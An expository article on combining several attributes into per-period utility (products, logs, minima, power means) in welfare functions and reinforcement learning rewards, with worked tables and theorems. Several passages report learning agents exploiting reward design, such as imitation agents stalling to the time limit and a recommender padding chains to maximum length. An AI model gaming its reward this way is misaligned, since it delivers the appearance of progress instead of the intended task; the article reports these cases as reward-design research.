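# Non-additive aggregation of per-period utility in reward and welfare functions

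## Attributes, periods and lifetimes

Non-additive aggregation of per-period utility scores a life, a policy or the behaviour of a learning machine in two steps. The first step combines the several things that matter in one period into a single number, using a formula other than a plain sum, such as a product or a minimum. The second step adds the numbers for all the periods. Economists use the method in welfare functions, which rate how well people fare. It is also used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can.

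Suppose that a person's welfare depends on health and income, and that someone scores both from 0 to 10 once a year.

| Year | Health | Income |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 9 | 4 |

Each row is a period, each column an attribute, and the whole table a trajectory. We write xₜ for the row of year t, so x₁ is (2, 8). A company training a chatbot might use the same kind of table to record the correctness and brevity of the chatbot's answers. Papers on language models call such columns reward channels, dimensions or criteria.

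Choosing attributes takes some care, because overlapping ones count the same benefit more than once. In an example from the decision-theory textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a flat-hunter weighs location, size and cost, then adds "short commute" and "can get up later" to the list. The flat-hunter now counts the good location three times.

Reducing the table to one number requires deciding how to combine health and income in the same year into a score for that year, and how to combine the yearly scores into a score for the lifetime. The two choices are independent, so a designer can, for example, multiply within years and add across them. *Revisiting Social Welfare in Bandits* (2025) covers a case where only the rows need combining. A bandit problem involves repeated choice among options with unknown payoffs. In this version, every round serves a different user and yields one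 expected reward, so each row has a single entry. The paper uses the geometric mean of the rounds instead of their sum, which gives more weight to badly served users. A lifetime-additive objective instead adds the rows, so any non-additive aggregation happens within them.

### Adding over time

In symbols, the lifetime-additive objective is

U = Σₜ u(xₜ) = u(x₁) + u(x₂) + u(x₃) + …

where u is the within-period formula and u(xₜ) the period utility of row t. The discounted version shrinks later periods by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

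U = Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ u(xₜ)

With γ = 0.9, ten units of period utility in year 3 count as 8.1.

Economists call this the discounted-utility model. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) traces it to an article that Paul Samuelson published in 1937. Samuelson denied that the formula had any connection to welfare, and called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise such a sum. Economists adopted the model almost at once anyway. In 1960 Tjalling Koopmans derived it from axioms, but he did not argue that it was realistic either.

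Their reservations were about what addition rules out. If only the (discounted) total counts, a steady life and a life of highs and lows are equally good when their totals are the same. The contents of one row also cannot change the value of another. In an example from Frederick and colleagues, a diner's choice between an Italian and a Thai restaurant tonight must not depend on where she ate last night, but few people choose restaurants that way. The restriction applies only between rows, so high income can make health worth more in the same year but not in any other year. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* raises a partial solution in an exercise about someone who likes wine, but not on consecutive days. Today's row can include an entry for whether there was wine yesterday. Adding up the days might then still work, though the table becomes wider.

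Reinforcement learning has the same structure under other names. In the standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the agent receives a reward at each time step and tries to maximise the expected return, which in the simplest case is the sum of the rewards. If a task has no natural end, this sum could be infinite, so the return usually discounts later rewards. States and actions can be long lists of readings and settings, but a reward is always a single number, so a designer who cares about several attributes has to merge them before the learner receives them. The merging formula is u, the reward is the period utility, and the return is U.

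Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, call this arrangement "returns of scalarised rewards" and describe it as the default in single-objective reinforcement learning. They illustrate it with car collisions, where the risk of injury rises non-linearly with the force of each impact. The risks add up over time, but many gentle bumps never amount to one hard crash. Work on several objectives more often uses a totals-first rule, which adds up each attribute over time and then applies the non-linear formula.

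*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) identifies exactly what a designer assumes by adding rewards. Any preferences over histories that obey the usual axioms of rational choice under risk can be represented by a sum of rewards, if the reward at each step is the change in the utility of the whole history so far. Such a reward may depend on everything that has ever happened. A reward that depends only on the latest step requires one more axiom, temporal γ-indifference. In the undiscounted case, this means that if two histories are equally likely, the agent does not mind which of them has a given extra step put in front of it. Preferences that satisfy all the axioms, and only those, can be represented by a sum of these step-by-step rewards, with a discount that may vary from step to step. The substantive assumption in a lifetime-additive objective is therefore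 that each step's reward depends on that step alone.

### Five ways to combine a row

Let a₁, …, aₙ be the attribute values in one row. The table applies the main within-period formulas to the three years above, with both weights in the weighted sum set to 1.

| Formula | Period utility | (2, 8) | (5, 5) | (9, 4) | U, undiscounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | w₁a₁ + … + wₙaₙ | 10 | 10 | 13 | 33 |
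| Product | a₁ × … × aₙ | 16 | 25 | 36 | 77 |
| Geometric mean | (a₁ × … × aₙ)^(1/n) | 4 | 5 | 6 | 15 |
| Sum of logs | ln a₁ + … + ln aₙ | 2.77 | 3.22 | 3.58 | 9.57 |
| Minimum | smallest of a₁, …, aₙ | 2 | 5 | 4 | 11 |

The totals in the last column are on different scales, so 77 cannot be meaningfully compared with 11. The useful comparisons are within each row. Years 1 and 2 tie under the sum, while every other formula favours the balanced year. Only the minimum ranks year 2 above year 3.

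The product, the geometric mean and the sum of logs rank the three years in the same order, as they would any set of years, because the geometric mean is the nth root of the product and the sum of logs is the product's logarithm. But the gaps between years differ. The product rises by 9 and then 11, the geometric mean by 1 each time, and the sum of logs by 0.45 and then 0.36. Lifetime totals depend on the size of these gaps, so replacing one formula with another can reverse the ranking of two trajectories.

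Language model training usually combines a response's reward scores in a weighted sum, as *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) describes. *LANG* (2026), on training models to reason in many languages, uses a stricter rule. It scores a response 0 or 1 on each of three attributes, which are keeping to the language of the question, having the right format and giving the correct answer. The overall reward is 1 if all three scores are 1, and 0 otherwise. When all the attributes are 0 or 1, the product, the geometric mean and the minimum all give this same result. A plain sum would give two points out of three to a wrong answer in the right language and format. The sum of logs can't be used, since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

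### The power mean

Three of the five formulas belong to one family. The power mean with exponent p is

Mₚ = ((a₁ᵖ + … + aₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

for positive values a₁, …, aₙ. At p = 1 it is the ordinary average, which is the equally weighted sum divided by n. At p = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so mathematicians define M₀ as the value it approaches, the geometric mean. As p goes to minus infinity it approaches the minimum. For the row (2, 8):

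| p | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 | −10 | −∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mₚ | 5 | 4.5 | 4 | 3.2 | 2.14 | 2 |

As p approaches 0, the power mean approaches the geometric mean. For p near 0, aᵖ is close to 1 + p ln a, so the average of the powers is close to 1 + p times the average logarithm. Raising that to the power 1/p gives, in the limit, e to the average logarithm, which is the geometric mean. As p approaches −∞, the power mean approaches the smallest entry. If every entry is divided by the smallest one, ratios above 1 vanish when raised to a large negative power and ratios equal to 1 stay at 1, so the average of the powers stays between 1/n and 1. Its (1/p)th power therefore tends to 1, and multiplying by the smallest entry to undo the division gives the limit.

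The table suggests that a row's score never rises as p falls, and *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) states this for any row of positive values. Reducing p lowers the score of an unbalanced row further and further but leaves that of a balanced row unchanged. Exponents above 1 instead raise the scores of unbalanced rows, which favours rows with one very high entry.

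In much of this literature, the columns represent people rather than goods. In Kim and colleagues' work, they are stakeholders, each with a separate reward function. In *Online Generalized-Mean Welfare Maximization* by Yang, Kumar and Kroer (2026), they are agents who receive items one after another, as when a food bank divides donations among pantries. When the columns are people, the sum is called utilitarian welfare, the geometric mean is called Nash welfare, and the minimum is called egalitarian welfare. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) links the minimum to John Rawls's theory of justice, with its concern for the worst-off. Yang and colleagues interpret p as the degree of aversion to inequality.

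The same arithmetic applies to persons and to goods, but the reasons for using it may differ. Someone may object on grounds of fairness to one person having 2 and another 8. Nobody is treated unfairly when a single person has poor health and a good income, so a case for multiplying those two must be based on what is good for that person.

### What the numbers mean

The importance of two formulas giving different gaps depends on whether utility is ordinal or cardinal. An ordinal utility represents only an order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Assigning 1, 2 and 3 to Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff expresses this ranking, and so does assigning 1, 2 and 100. A cardinal utility also represents the relative sizes of the gaps, which can be measured by finding the odds at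 which the traveller considers a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam exactly as good as Bangkok. If those odds give a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, then Bangkok has a utility of 3/4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

The calculation assumes that a lottery is worth its expected utility, the sum of each prize's utility times its probability, which here is 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4. Only the zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, so any other cardinal scale for the same preferences has the form a·u + b, where a > 0.

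Ordinal numbers cannot be meaningfully averaged. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an even chance of 2 or 4 averages 3, and an even chance of 0 or 5 averages 2.5. Relabelling the 5 as a 10 preserves the order of the four outcomes but raises the second gamble's average to 5, above the first's. The ranking reverses in the same way if each pair represents two years of a life and the values are added, so a lifetime-additive objective needs cardinal period utilities.

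This is easy to overlook because only the order matters for a single row. *Easier, but Not Easy* (2026), a paper on computing fair allocations, uses the fact that maximising a power mean is the same problem as maximising a sum of powers (with a minus sign when p is negative), since the outer root only changes the scale. Dropping the root is harmless when scoring one row, but when the scores of many rows are added, it changes the gaps between them and possibly the best trajectory.

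Two goods are perfect substitutes if one can replace the other at a fixed rate, like potatoes from two farms. They are complements if each is worth more when there is more of the other, like left and right shoes. In a weighted sum, attributes are perfect substitutes. Under the minimum, they are complements like shoes, because raising one attribute above the other adds nothing. If utility is the product of health and income, one more point of health adds as many units of utility as the person has points of income, so health and income are also complements.

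The obvious mathematical test for whether two goods are complements is whether the cross-derivative of u is positive, meaning that the marginal worth of one good rises with the amount of the other. Weinstein (2020), in *Direct Complementarity*, explains why economists distrust this test: replacing u by an increasing function of u preserves the ranking of bundles but can change the sign of the cross-derivative. For example, the product of two attributes and the sum of their logs rank bundles identically, yet the cross-derivative is 1 for the product and 0 for the sum of logs. This difference is an artefact of scale when someone chooses a single bundle. It becomes real when period utilities are added over time, because then only the zero and unit of u can be changed, and those changes cannot alter the sign. A designer who picks the product therefore treats health as worth more in prosperous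 years, while the sum of logs makes its worth independent of income.

### What counts as a period

A year is a natural period for a person. There are more options for an artificial agent. Sutton and Barto point out that time steps need not be fixed intervals of real time and can be any successive stages of a decision. Many tasks also divide into episodes, such as single games or runs through a maze. The environment resets after each episode, and the next one begins independently of how the last one ended.

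A period can be a whole episode. In *CorrGRPO* (2026), a paper on training language models with several rewards, a trajectory may be one response or a long sequence of interactions with an environment, and each reward component scores the whole trajectory. If an agent runs a thousand such episodes, the table has a thousand rows, and U is the sum of the episode scores.

If the within-period formula is a weighted sum and there is no discounting, the length of the period makes no difference, because the entries add up to the same total however one groups them. With any other formula, the length matters. Suppose a coding agent earns 2 for correctness and 0 for documentation in the first half of an episode, and 0 and 2 in the second half. Multiplying the two scores within each half and adding the results gives 0 + 0 = 0. Totaling each score over the whole episode and then multiplying gives 2 ×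 2 = 4. The right choice depends on whether someone needs the documentation while the code is being written or only when it is finished.

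## How the formula changes which trajectory is best

Take three people who each live for two years, with health and income again on scales from 0 to 10.

| Trajectory | Year 1 (health, income) | Year 2 (health, income) |
|---|---|---|
| P | (1, 1) | (9, 9) |
| Q | (5, 5) | (5, 5) |
| R | (9, 1) | (1, 9) |

P has a very bad year and then a very good one, Q has two middling years, and R is healthy but poor in the first year and rich but ill in the second. Health and income each total 10 over every life, so any difference in score must come from how the good and bad values are distributed across the two years.

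| Formula | P | Q | R | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 20 | 20 | 20 | all tie |
| Sum of products | 82 | 50 | 18 | P, then Q, then R |
| Sum of geometric means | 10 | 10 | 6 | P and Q tie, then R |
| Sum of logs | 4.39 | 6.44 | 4.39 | Q, then P and R tie |
| Sum of minima | 10 | 10 | 2 | P and Q tie, then R |
| Product of totals | 100 | 100 | 100 | all tie |

The last row is a totals-first rule. Like the plain sum, it depends only on the totals, so it ranks all three lives equally.

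The other four formulas all rank Q above R because each scores (5, 5) above both (9, 1) and (1, 9), so Q scores higher than R in both years. P contains both the best year in the table and the worst. It ranks above Q only if the gain from moving from (5, 5) to (9, 9) is larger than the loss from moving from (5, 5) to (1, 1). Under the product, the gain is 56 and the loss is 24. Under the geometric mean, both are 4. Under the sum of logs, the gain is 1.18 and the loss is 3.22.

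### Which changes of formula are harmless

The product, the geometric mean and the sum of logs rank single years identically, but they give three different rankings of P, Q and R. The only change to u that is sure to preserve the ranking of lives is a positive affine change, which multiplies u by a positive number a and adds a constant b. Over n periods, it turns the total U into aU + nb. If every trajectory has n periods, nb is the same for all of them, so their order stays the same. Discounting replaces nb with b(1 + γ + … + γⁿ⁻¹), which is also the same for all of them.

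Any other increasing change will reverse some ranking, provided that period utility can vary continuously. If f is increasing but not a straight line, there are utilities m − d, m and m + d for which f(m) is not halfway between f(m − d) and f(m + d). A life with m in both years ties with a life of m − d and m + d when the formula is u, but one of the two ranks higher when the formula is f(u). If that life is made very slightly worse, it ranks lower under u but still ranks higher under f(u).

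P and Q tie under the geometric mean because P's yearly values of 1 and 9 have the same total as Q's 5 and 5. Squaring each year's geometric mean gives the product, which ranks P higher. If we instead double the logarithm of each year's geometric mean, we get the sum of logs, and Q comes out ahead. If P's second year were (8.9, 8.9), the geometric mean would rank P below Q, at 9.9 against 10, while the product would still rank P well above Q, at about 80 against 50.

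Gérard Debreu proved the general theorem behind this in 1960, as *Separability*, a chapter of *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, explains. Preferences over lists can come from adding up a score for each entry if and only if they are strongly separable, meaning that when two lists agree in some places, the values in those places make no difference to which list is better. (Lists with only two entries need a different condition.) He also showed that the summed score is unique except for its zero and unit, if the range of possible lists is rich enough. The chapter offers this as an answer to economists who thought any numbers in the right order would do equally well. If the entries are years, we can infer the size of the gaps in score between years from someone's preferences between whole lives.

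Similarly, in reinforcement learning, *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) proves that the reward function behind an agent's preferences between stretches of behaviour is unique up to a positive affine transformation. Preferences between whole policies are compatible with a wider range of reward functions. According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), two reward functions put all policies in the same order exactly when three operations can turn one into the other. The first multiplies the reward by a positive number. The second redistributes reward among the possible results of an action without changing the action's average reward. The third, potential shaping, adds a bonus when the agent enters a state and subtracts it when the agent leaves. These bonuses depend on the agent's state, whereas replacing a product with a sum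 of logs changes how the attributes combine, and there is no reason to expect the difference to cancel out in the same way.

A designer can also measure how far two formulas disagree. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) propose a coefficient that compares two rankings of the same trajectories pair by pair and adjusts for ties. It runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. They designed it to compare a reward function with a person's preferences, but it also works for two reward functions. On P, Q and R, the coefficient is 0.82 for the product and the geometric mean, 0.5 for the geometric mean and the sum of logs, and 0 for the product and the sum of logs. Three trajectories are too few for a serious test, but a designer could calculate the coefficient on a few hundred recorded episodes before choosing a formula.

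### Whether good things coincide

In both P and R, health is 1 in one year and 9 in the other, and so is income. The lives differ only in whether the good health and the good income arrive in the same year. Any formula that adds a score for health to a score for income each year, and then adds up the years, gives P and R the same total, whatever functions produce the two scores. The sum of logs is such a formula. Although it equals the logarithm of a product, its total over the two years doesn't depend on whether good health and good income coincide.

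A formula's cross-derivative determines how it treats coincidence. Eeckhoudt, Rey and Schlesinger (2006), in *A Good Sign for Multivariate Risk Taking*, explain its sign through a choice between gambles. Someone has wealth x and health y and may lose k of the wealth and c of the health. One gamble is an even chance of losing either the wealth or the health. The other is an even chance of losing both or neither. A person who always prefers the first gamble is correlation averse. In terms of expected utility, the preference is

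½u(x − k, y) + ½u(x, y − c) ≥ ½u(x, y) + ½u(x − k, y − c)

and rearranging the terms shows that the loss of wealth must cost at least as much utility in poor health as in good health. For the inequality to hold at every starting point and for losses of every size, extra wealth must never be worth more when health is better. That is the same as a cross-derivative of zero or less everywhere.

The inequality still holds after both sides are doubled, which removes the halves and leaves two sums of two utilities. As Eeckhoudt and colleagues point out, the same preference then applies to two periods of one life. The correlation-averse person would rather have one loss in each period than both losses in the same period. If x and y are both 9 and k and c are both 8, this is a preference for R over P. (The definition allows for indifference, which is how the sum of logs qualifies.)

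Bruno de Finetti introduced the idea in a 1952 article. Richard (1975) brought it to economics in *Multivariate Risk Aversion, Utility Independence and Separable Utility Functions*, which showed that additive utility functions do not have this kind of aversion. For health and wealth, the right sign of the cross-derivative isn't obvious. Money may be worth less to someone too ill to enjoy it, or worth more because it pays for care. Eeckhoudt and colleagues cite two studies by Kip Viscusi and William Evans. The first, from 1990, found a positive cross-derivative in data on workplace injuries. The second, from 1991, looked only at minor injuries and found one that was almost always negative.

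The minimum has a kink wherever health equals income, so it has no cross-derivative there. We can still compare P and R, and the minimum gives 10 to P and 2 to R, so it strongly rewards the coincidence of health and income.

### Whether good and bad years balance out

In P and Q, health and income are equal every year, so the ranking of these lives depends on how u grows when both attributes grow together. For a year (s, s), the product is s², the geometric mean is s and the sum of logs is 2 ln s. Doubling both attributes quadruples the product, so one great year can outweigh several terrible ones, and the product favours an uneven life. The geometric mean only doubles, so it is neutral. The sum of logs rises by the same amount with every doubling, so each further point adds less, and the sum favours an even life. The product favours uneven lives more strongly when there are more attributes.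 With three, it is s³, and doubling all of them makes the year worth eight times as much.

The product is easy to misread because it is linear in health when income is fixed and linear in income when health is fixed. It curves only when both change. Formulas that look cautious can also favour a gamble. Someone who multiplies health to the power 0.9 by income to the power 0.9 is risk averse about each attribute separately, but scores the certain outcome (5, 5) at about 18 and an even chance of (0, 0) or (10, 10) at about 32. *Bidimensional Risk Aversion* (Eeckhoudt, Pagani and Peluso, 2017) uses the same choice to distinguish risk aversion about each attribute separately from risk aversion about both together. Someone who is risk averse about both together takes the certain (5, 5) whatever the sign of the cross-derivative.

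The five formulas in the next table show that a formula can have one of the two properties without the other. Each applies an increasing function to health times income, so all five rank single years identically.

| Period utility, with h = health and i = income | P | Q | R | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h × i | 82 | 50 | 18 | P, Q, R |
| Square root of h × i | 10 | 10 | 6 | P and Q tie, then R |
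| Fourth root of h × i | 4 | 4.47 | 3.46 | Q, P, R |
| Log of h × i | 4.39 | 6.44 | 4.39 | Q, then P and R tie |
| −1 / (h × i) | −1.01 | −0.08 | −0.22 | Q, R, P |

The formulas further down the table are more concave. At the square root, the preference for alternating very good and very bad years disappears, but a life still ranks higher if health and income are high in the same year. That advantage disappears at the logarithm. A designer who wants health and income to reinforce each other, but doesn't want one very good year to make up for a very bad one, could use something like the fourth root. In the last row, having high health and income in the same year lowers a life's rank. P now comes last because health and income are both low in its first year.

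If v = f(u), the cross-derivative of v is f″ × u₁ × u₂ + f′ × u₁₂, where u₁ and u₂ are the marginal worths of the two attributes and u₁₂ is the cross-derivative of u. When f bends downwards, f″ is negative, and if the bend is sharp enough, the first term outweighs the second. For the logarithm of the product h × i, the two terms are −1/(h × i) and +1/(h × i), which cancel. *Decomposing the Cross Derivatives of a Multiattribute Utility Function* shows that if a person's ranking of sure outcomes comes from an additive value function, such as ln h + ln i, the person is averse to coincidence if and only if they are risk averse about that value. Undoing the logarithm to recover the product makes the person risk seeking about the additive value.

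### The same numbers as gambles

Risk brings in coincidence in the same way. The average of a product is

E[xy] = E[x] × E[y] + Cov(x, y)

where the covariance, Cov(x, y), is the average of (x − E[x])(y − E[y]). It is positive if x and y tend to be high together.

One gamble gives an even chance of (1, 1) or (9, 9) for health and income, and another gives an even chance of (1, 9) or (9, 1). In both gambles, health and income are each equally likely to be 1 or 9, so each averages 5. The covariance is +16 in the first gamble and −16 in the second, so the expected products are 25 + 16 = 41 and 25 − 16 = 9. If health and income were independent, the expected product would be 25. The expected sum of logs is 2.20 in all three cases because it depends only on the odds for each attribute separately.

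The figures 41 and 9 are half the totals for P and R, because each gamble draws one year at random from one of those lives. The covariance formula therefore also explains the product's row in the first table. Over n periods, the sum of products is n times the product of the two averages, plus n times the covariance over time. This gives 2 × (25 + 16) = 82 for P, 2 × 25 = 50 for Q and 2 × (25 − 16) = 18 for R. When trajectories have the same length and the same total of each attribute, a sum of two-attribute products ranks them only by covariance.

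When the formula multiplies attribute scores, an evaluator can't compare agents using only the average for each attribute. Suppose two chatbots both average 5 for correctness and 5 for brevity. The first chatbot's answers score either 9 on both or 1 on both, so its average product is 41. The second chatbot's answers always score 9 on one and 1 on the other, so its average product is 9. The evaluator has to multiply the scores for each answer before averaging.

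### Where the effort goes

Suppose an agent has 10 units of effort to divide between two attributes in each period, and each unit raises an attribute by one point. A weighted sum with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 gives 0.6a + 0.4(10 − a) = 4 + 0.2a, where a is the effort spent on the first attribute. The score rises with a, so the agent puts all 10 units into the first attribute and scores 6, whereas an even split scores 5. Weights of 0.51 and 0.49 would lead to the same allocation, but swapping them would move all the effort to the other attribute, so a small error in the weights can completely change the agent's behaviour.

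With equal exponents, the product score is a(10 − a), which is highest at a = 5, so the agent splits its effort evenly and scores 25. With exponents of 0.6 and 0.4, the same difference in emphasis would shift the split only modestly, to 6 and 4.

The geometric mean, the sum of logs and the minimum also lead to an even split, so this test doesn't distinguish them from the product. They differ from the product when the agent can move effort between periods. Suppose it has 20 units to spend over two periods. Under the product, it does best by spending all 20 in one period, because (10, 10) and (0, 0) total 100, while (5, 5) twice totals 50. Under the geometric mean and the minimum, both plans score 10. Under the sum of logs, the agent does best by spreading its effort evenly, and an empty period scores negative infinity.

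Whether two attributes are high at the same time matters when the agent can't control one of them. Suppose a person knows that her health will be 9 this year and 1 next year, and she has 10 units of income to spread over the two years. If each year's utility is the product of health and income, she does best to spend all 10 this year. Under the geometric mean or the minimum, she spends 9 now and 1 later, which is P in reverse. With a sum of logs, her health doesn't affect the choice, and she spends 5 each year. With −1/(h × i), she spends 2.5 now and saves 7.5 for next year. Eeckhoudt and colleagues prove the general result that, if the cross-derivative is negative, a person with diminishing returns to income saves more when she expects her health to decline.

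Developers of language models face the effort problem when they reward both quality and brevity. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) trains a model on the steps of its reasoning and rejects a plain sum because the points for a short answer can offset a loss of quality. Its reward multiplies a score for useful steps by one factor for each of four kinds of low-value step, and then by a factor that shrinks slowly as the number of steps grows. Since the brevity factor only scales the score for useful steps, shortening an answer helps only if the useful steps remain. In a pure product, one bad category could reduce the whole reward to zero, so the paper caps each penalty to keep the factors for low-value steps above zero.

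### Episodes of different length

These comparisons all hold the number of periods fixed. Many agents can decide when to stop, and for them adding a constant b to u can change which trajectory is best, because the total added, nb, is larger for a longer episode. Suppose that both attributes are 0.5 at every step, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent can continue for ten steps or stop immediately and score 0.

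| Formula | One step | Ten steps | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | 10 | carry on |
| Product | 0.25 | 2.5 | carry on |
| Geometric mean | 0.5 | 5 | carry on |
| Sum of logs | −1.39 | −13.9 | stop |
| Sum of logs, plus 2 | 0.61 | 6.1 | carry on |

On this scale, a log agent never gains by taking another step, since even a perfect (1, 1) scores 0. A product agent gains 0.0001 even from a step at (0.01, 0.01), so it has no reason to stop however badly things are going. Adding 2 to the log formula at each step doesn't change how equal-length episodes rank, but it can make an agent continue when it would otherwise quit. In a welfare function, the constant determines whether an extra year of poor health and low income makes a life better or worse, so choosing where u equals zero is a substantive judgement.

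Researchers ran into this problem in imitation learning, where an agent learns its reward from an expert's demonstrations. In one common method, a second network called a discriminator estimates the probability D that an action came from the expert, and the agent gets more reward when D is higher. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) noticed in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that the usual reward formulas have a fixed sign. The reward −log(1 − D) is never negative, so the agent gains by staying alive whatever it does. The reward log D is never positive, so each step lowers the agent's total and it gains by finishing early. Both problems arise because the software assigns zero reward after the episode ends.

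Their smallest example has two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. With the positive reward and a discount of 0.99, the two moves are worth about 0.3 and 0.48, which gives the expert a return of about 0.77. An agent that goes back to state 1 once before finishing gets nothing for the backward move but collects the first reward twice, so its return is higher, at about 1.06, even though it takes longer to reach the goal.

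Later experiments found this effect in practice. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) reports that agents with positive rewards ran to the time limit and failed in every environment tested. Negative rewards worked well where completing the task was the only way to end an episode. Where an episode could also end in other ways, agents with negative rewards finished sooner and succeeded less often. A wrong sign can therefore go unnoticed if the test environment favours it. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks for imitation learning and related algorithms, checks for this bias with two three-state environments in which the agent can end the episode or keep going. Every reward is +1 in one and −1 in the other, so an algorithm biased towards either stopping or continuing passes one test and fails the other.

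Hou, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *ProRL*, trained a recommender system to lead a user through a chain of suggestions from, say, science fiction to comedy. They tried three rewards. Under each, an extra suggestion added a positive amount on average, and within a few hundred training steps the system produced nearly identical chains of the maximum length, ten items, for every user. Hou and colleagues accept that the best chains may well be long, but argue that the system never finds them because adding items is a much easier way to gain reward than choosing better ones. They subtract the average reward per suggestion from each suggestion's reward, so that a typical extra item gains nothing. This gave chains of more reasonable length and better final results. But they estimate the average early in training and then freeze it, so a system whose later suggestions beat that average can again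 gain reward by adding more.

The reward for stopping also affects which trajectory is best. *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to revise an image over several rounds and declare when it is done. The main version subtracts 0.5 from the reward if the model stops on a wrong image and adds nothing if it stops on a correct one. The researchers then added a bonus for stopping correctly and a penalty for editing an image that was already correct. With these changes, stopping became the better choice whenever the model was at least 50% confident that the image was correct, whereas before it had to be certain. Accuracy fell from 82 to 79, and in 112 of the 116 failures the model had declared a wrong image finished.

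The affine result still applies to such agents if the designer counts the periods after stopping. An episode that ends after three steps out of ten becomes a ten-row table whose last seven rows are zeros. Adding b to all ten rows preserves every ranking, but adding it only to the first three can change some. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) makes the same point using potential-based shaping. Adding a constant c to every reward is equivalent to giving every state a potential of c/(γ − 1), which is harmless if the episode never ends. But final states must have a potential of zero, so the equivalence fails when episodes can end, and the best policy may change. Kostrikov and colleagues solved their version of the problem by letting the agent learn a reward for the time after an episode ends, instead of fixing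 it at zero.

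## The case for adding the attributes

A weighted sum with equal weights gives P, Q and R the same score. That tie is correct for someone who doesn't care whether good health and a good income arrive in the same year, or whether good years alternate with bad ones. The theoretical case for adding rests on theorems that derive a sum from this kind of indifference.

### Additive independence

Two attributes are additively independent if preferences between lotteries depend only on each attribute's own odds, not on which values occur together. Peter Fishburn's *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets* (1965) proved that the utility of a row is then a sum of separate functions, one for each attribute:

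u(h, i) = f(h) + g(i)

The proof for two attributes is short. Pick a reference level for each attribute, say 1, and set u(1, 1) = 0. For any row (h, i), compare two lotteries. The first gives an even chance of (h, i) or (1, 1), and the second an even chance of (h, 1) or (1, i). In both, health is equally likely to be h or 1, and income is equally likely to be i or 1, so additive independence implies indifference:

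½u(h, i) + ½u(1, 1) = ½u(h, 1) + ½u(1, i)

If we double both sides and drop the zero, we get u(h, i) = u(h, 1) + u(1, i). The first term depends only on health and the second only on income. With more attributes, repeating this step separates them one at a time. Fishburn assumed only that the person ranks lotteries by expected utility, so u need not be continuous and an attribute can be a category, such as the language of an answer. The converse also holds, because the expected value of f(h) + g(i) depends only on the separate probabilities of h and i.

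The functions f and g can be curved, so the theorem supports the sum of logs as much as the weighted sum. A weighted sum of the raw scores also requires assuming that the person is neutral about risk in each attribute. For example, a guaranteed health score of 5 must be exactly as good as an even chance of 1 or 9.

Under a lifetime-additive objective, a designer can test for additive independence by asking whether P and R are equally good. If either is better, no sum of separate functions can represent that ranking.

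Bacchus and Grove (1995) give an example in *Graphical models for preference and utility* where the condition fails. A person has a utility of 5 for being healthy and wealthy, 2 for being only healthy, 1 for being only wealthy and 0 for being neither. If all four outcomes are equally likely, expected utility is 2. If the person is instead equally likely to be both or neither, health and wealth each still have a probability of one half, but expected utility rises to 2.5.

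The other example comes from *Multi-Attribute Utility Theory* (von Winterfeldt and Fischer, 1973), a review of methods for helping people make decisions. One gamble pays either a new Porsche with 4,000 dollars or an old Volkswagen with next to nothing. The other pays either the Porsche with next to nothing or the Volkswagen with 4,000 dollars. Von Winterfeldt and Fischer expect most people to choose the second gamble, because it gives a fairly good outcome either way. Unlike the person in the first example, people who choose this way dislike having good things coincide. So rejecting additive independence isn't by itself a reason to multiply the attributes, since a product would predict the wrong choice in the Porsche case.

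Two attributes, h and i, can also become additively independent once a third attribute z has a known value. Bacchus and Grove study this case, which gives u = f(h, z) + g(i, z). For a chatbot, z might be the type of question. Brevity may matter much less for legal questions than for casual ones, but a designer could still add correctness and brevity within each type, using different weights for each.

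Another argument for addition applies when utility has neither a ceiling nor a floor. In *Generalized Utility Independence and Some Implications*, Fishburn and Keeney (1975) consider additive, multiplicative and "quasi-additive" formulas, and show that in this case either the formula is additive or some preferences reverse. In the multiplicative case, for example, utility might be a health factor times an income factor, plus a constant. If the income factor can be negative, then at some incomes a higher health factor makes life worse. If neither factor ever changes sign, their product doesn't either, so utility is bounded above or below by the constant. This is a problem for multiplying profits and losses, but not for multiplying scores from 0 to 10, because those scores are bounded and never negative.

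### Choices without risk

Debreu's theorem, from *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (1960), also yields a sum, but from a weaker condition. It concerns the ranking of sure outcomes, and its main premise is the strong separability described earlier. Von Winterfeldt and Fischer point out that an additive formula for gambles is also an additive formula for sure outcomes, but the reverse doesn't follow.

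A product of attribute scores ranks single years the same way as the sum of their logs, so that ranking has an additive representation. But the product's expected value depends on whether high scores tend to occur together, so additive independence fails. A designer who has asked people only to rank single years therefore can't cite Debreu's theorem as a reason to prefer a sum to a product.

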